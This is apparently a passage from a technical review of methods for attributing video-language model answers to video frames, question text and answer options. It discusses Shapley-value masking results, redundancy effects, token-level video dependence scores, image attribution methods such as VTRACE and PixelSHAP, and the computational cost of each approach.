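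In the three models that receive the most frames, a single frame contributes much less than a single word. VideoLLaMA3 is an exception only when the contributions of its frames are added together, which gives video a share of 0.30 on EgoSchema and 0.36 on HD-EPIC. Pollard and Wray found its video contribution especially strong on LVBench and describe it as the only model in which video isn't consistently under-represented. However, InternVideo's video share also reached 0.34 on HD-EPIC and LVBench, where its accuracy was only 0.15 and 0.25 respectively.

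Some of VideoLLaMA3's larger share could be noise. Both measures ignore the sign of each score, so sampling errors add up across frames instead of cancelling, and VideoLLaMA3 has the most frames. But LongVA got only 0.12 on EgoSchema with 128 frames, so the number of frames can't be the whole explanation.

### Does a small share mean that the model neglects the video?

Pollard and Wray conclude that the models under-use video, but their own masking experiments make this doubtful for the better models. On 50 EgoSchema questions, hiding the whole video lowered LLaVA-Video's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.46, or thirteen fewer correct answers, while hiding the question raised it to 0.76, or only two more. Yet the video and the question had the same modality contribution, 0.15.

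Redundant frames could explain the mismatch. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.8 only when it has both the text of the answer options and at least one of 20 interchangeable frames. For each order in which the parts can be added, the Shapley value credits the 0.8 to the part that completes the combination, and it then averages over all orders. A frame gets the credit only when the text comes before all 20 frames, which happens in one of 21 orders on average. The text therefore gets 0.76, and the frames share 0.04. The video's modality contribution is 5 per cent, although hiding the video would remove the entire effect. If the video counted as a single part, it would get 0.4, the same as the text.

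Redundancy can therefore lower both the score of each frame and the total share attributed to the video. Hiding the whole video at once is a better way to test whether a model neglects it. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, did this with twenty models and 600 questions from the Video-MME benchmark. Lee also tested sixteen of the models with one frame repeated throughout and with all the frames in random order.

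| Model | Black screen | One frame repeated | Shuffled frames | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.351 | 0.443 | 0.628 | 0.638 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.377 | 0.482 | 0.625 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.522 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.332 | not tested | not tested | 0.622 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.237 | not tested | not tested | 0.552 |

The video raised the accuracy of LLaVA-Video-7B by 29 points, so that model does use it. Repeating a single frame provided only 9 of those points, so the frames did not all contain the same evidence, though neighbouring frames could still have duplicated one another. Qwen3-VL-8B gained only 11 points from the video, so neglect of the video is a more plausible explanation for that model. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Lee could access only through interfaces, gained about 30 points each. Both are small models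 that newer ones have since surpassed.

Restoring the order of the frames gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B another 7.8 points, or about 47 questions, so Lee goes too far in also concluding that no current architecture uses frame order at the resolution tested. The result also depends on the questions. *INFACT* (2026) shuffled or reversed the frames for questions whose answers depend on order. On its measure of sensitivity to these changes, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.337 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.719.

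The blank frames are a third possible reason for the low frame scores. Most of Pollard and Wray's coalitions mix real frames with zeroed ones, and the flicker may make the real frames harder for the model to use. Lee's black screens avoid the flicker but are still unusual input. VideoLLaMA3 accepts up to 180 frames, so one could leave out the hidden frames and compute the scores again. If the video's share rose sharply, the blank frames would have caused part of the low scores.

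Researchers with access to a model's internals can test whether the model registers evidence without using it. *SPOD* (2026) looks for distinctive frames in the middle layers of video-language models and reports fewer errors about time after making more use of them. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) finds that attention often concentrates on one frame, such as frame 1 in Video-LLaVA. A user who can only query the model can't tell whether it failed to register the evidence or registered it without using it, because hiding the frame leaves the answer unchanged in both cases.

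### How far to trust the frame scores

Pollard and Wray noticed that frames with almost the same content could get very different scores. If the frames were interchangeable, their exact Shapley values would be equal. The model may have responded to the frames' positions or to small differences between them, but sampling error is at least as likely an explanation. An average EgoSchema question has about 133 words, so with 180 frames there are about 313 parts. Revealing them all in one order takes 314 runs, so 5,000 runs cover only about 16 orders.

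The scores do carry some information, though. When Pollard and Wray hid the frames with negative scores, VideoLLaMA3's accuracy rose by 12 points on EgoSchema and 15 on HD-EPIC. When they hid the frames with positive scores, LLaVA-Video lost 26 points on EgoSchema, as many as when they hid the whole video. As with Price and Damen's distracting frames, a user would need to know the answer to obtain the accuracy gains.

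Individual scores were often hard to interpret. The answer to one HD-EPIC question was the jack of spades, but the frame that showed the card scored close to zero. Pollard and Wray also asked Gemini to rank the frames by importance and found almost no correlation with the Shapley ranking. This is weak evidence for their inference that the models often rely on irrelevant frames, because nobody checked Gemini's ranking of up to 180 frames, and noise in the Shapley values would also lower the correlation. The Shapley ranking also ignored the sign of the values, so a frame that misled the model could rank as high as one that helped it.

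### More answer options

In the better models, the answer options received the largest share of the attribution, and hiding them generally reduced accuracy most. Pollard and Wray compare the task to matching a video with a caption. In their EgoSchema example, nouns that appeared only in wrong options, such as "hat" and "fence", raised the logit of the correct answer. This can happen if the words help the model rule out the wrong options.

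To test how much the number of options mattered, Pollard and Wray added 5, 10, 15 or 20 wrong answers taken from other questions. As they added more, the per-feature contribution of the answers fell, while those of the video and the question rose. Part of this change is arithmetic, because options that are easy to dismiss add many words with small scores. This lowers the average for the answers and raises the other two shares even if the model uses the video no more than before.

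Accuracy gives better evidence. With 10 extra options per question, VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema fell from 70 to 68 per cent with the video and from 44 to 28 per cent without it. The extra options therefore made the video more useful, although some of the fall without the video comes from having more wrong answers to guess. On LVBench, hiding the video lowered the model's accuracy by 20 points before the options were added and by only 15 afterwards. For the other three models in this test, hiding the video lowered accuracy more on both datasets once the options were added.

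### Which words of the answer depend on the video?

One can also turn the question round and score the words of the answer instead of the frames. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Video-KTR*, keep the model's answer fixed and compare the probability of each token with and without the video:

$$\Delta_i^{\text{vis}} = \bigl|\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, v, q) - \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \tilde v, q)\bigr|.$$

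Here $v$ is the video, $\tilde v$ is the video with its features set to zero, and $q$ is the text of the question. If the probability of "blue" falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the word scores 2.08. If the probability of "the" falls from 0.95 to 0.90, it scores 0.05. A second score uses shuffled frames in place of $\tilde v$ and tends to be high for words such as "first" and "then".

These scores show which words depend on the video, but not which frames they depend on. Linking words to frames would require hiding individual frames and recording the effect on each word. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) does something similar for speech recognition from sound and video of the speaker's lips. It computes a Shapley value for every pair of input feature and output token.

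The earlier words of the answer can also hide a later word's dependence on the video. Once the answer contains "he jumps and dunks the", the model can predict "ball" without using the video. "Ball" therefore gets a low score even if the video determined the words before it. A low score means only that the video added little to what the preceding words implied. Because the formula drops the sign, a word that the video made less likely can score as high as one it made more likely.

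Wang and colleagues use the scores to choose which tokens to train on. They take the highest-scoring tokens on each measure, add those the model was most uncertain about, and update the model only on these. Their model, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 42.7 per cent on Video-Holmes, a test of reasoning about suspense films, close to GPT-4o's 42.0. The result is some evidence that the scores pick out useful tokens for training, but it doesn't test any individual score. The method requires token probabilities for a fixed answer and the ability to blank the video features, so it doesn't work through an interface that returns only text.

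### Testing token scores on images

When a model reasons at length before answering, the words that precede the answer can hide the visual evidence for it. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, a method that follows influence from the image through the reasoning to the answer. In one picture, direct attribution ranked the patch with an officer's cap 164th of 176, while counting every path through the reasoning raised it to second. VTRACE needs access to the model's attention weights and internal representations, and all of its results are for still images.

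Yuan and colleagues, however, test the attributions by perturbing the input. They fix the model's original response, remove or restore image patches in order of their scores, and record how probable the response is at each step. On the MMStar benchmark with Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE scored 0.600 on insertion and 0.352 on deletion. The best other method scored 0.563 and 0.384, and ReAGent, which computes its scores by perturbing the input, scored 0.505 and 0.458. The same test could be run on video frames, but it would need a baseline and fill suited to video, so these figures don't show how well such attributions would do on video.

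VTRACE also has a useful way to compare images with text. It treats the whole image as one part and all the text as another. If $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ are the drops in the response's log-probability when the image, the text or both are masked, the image's Shapley value is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\bigl(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\bigr).$$

This takes four runs of the model, however many patches there are. For video, the same formula would give the 20 interchangeable frames a total of 0.4 instead of 0.04.

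### Objects in closed models

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) describes PixelSHAP, a method that scores the objects in a photograph for models that return only text. PixelSHAP outlines the objects, hides various combinations of them and compares each new answer with the original by cosine similarity. It then uses Shapley values to divide the changes among the objects. Goldshmidt tested it on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

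To check the scores, Goldshmidt had GPT-4o write a question about each photograph and name the object needed to answer it. PixelSHAP ranked that object first for 61 per cent of questions when tested on GPT-4o and 67 per cent on Gemini. Always choosing the most central object would have been right 37 per cent of the time. The test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model might base its answer on something other than the object GPT-4o named.

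The shape of the mask mattered too. With GPT-4o, a mask that followed the object's outline found the named object 58 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a plain rectangle. The best result came from a rectangle that left neighbouring objects visible. The plain rectangle changed the answers most, probably because it hid more of the picture, so a larger change in the answer didn't mean a better explanation.

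*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach for concepts. It finds images that contain a concept, masks the area where the concept appears and measures the change in the model's output, including for models that write captions. Both methods apply to images. For video, one could use object tracks in place of objects, but errors in the tracks would affect the scores, and the model would have to process the whole video again for every altered copy.

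### The cost for a long video

The number of runs depends far more on the method than on the question. The table is for a model that receives 180 frames, as VideoLLaMA3 did.

| Procedure | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Hide the whole video | 2 |
| Treat the video and the text as two parts | 4 |
| Hide ten fragments in turn, then each frame of the most important one | 29 |
| Hide each frame in turn | 181 |
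| Fit a linear formula with 5 to 10 altered copies per frame | 900 to 1,800 |
| Pollard and Wray's Shapley values, including the words | 5,000 |
| One pass of Wijayasingha's search for sufficient frames | 16,289 |

If each run takes ten seconds, hiding each frame in turn takes half an hour, Pollard and Wray's procedure takes about 14 hours, and the search for sufficient frames takes 45 hours. If the answers vary at random, repeating every query five times takes five times as long. Running queries in parallel saves time, but a commercial provider will normally still charge for each one.

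Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce the number of runs for long documents by scoring paragraphs first and dividing only the important ones into sentences and words. The 29-run procedure does the same for video. Like the shortcut for objects, it can miss evidence that appears in more than one place.

More runs don't help if the relevant moment was missing from the model's input. The LVBench videos in Pollard and Wray's sample average 3,800 seconds, so 180 frames are about 21 seconds apart. A dunk that falls between two frames is missing from the input, and every frame may score low because the model had to guess. A user who controls the sampling can check this by giving the model more frames from the relevant minute. A closed interface that accepts a whole video may choose the frames itself, so the user can't be sure that an edited copy gives the model the same moments as the original.
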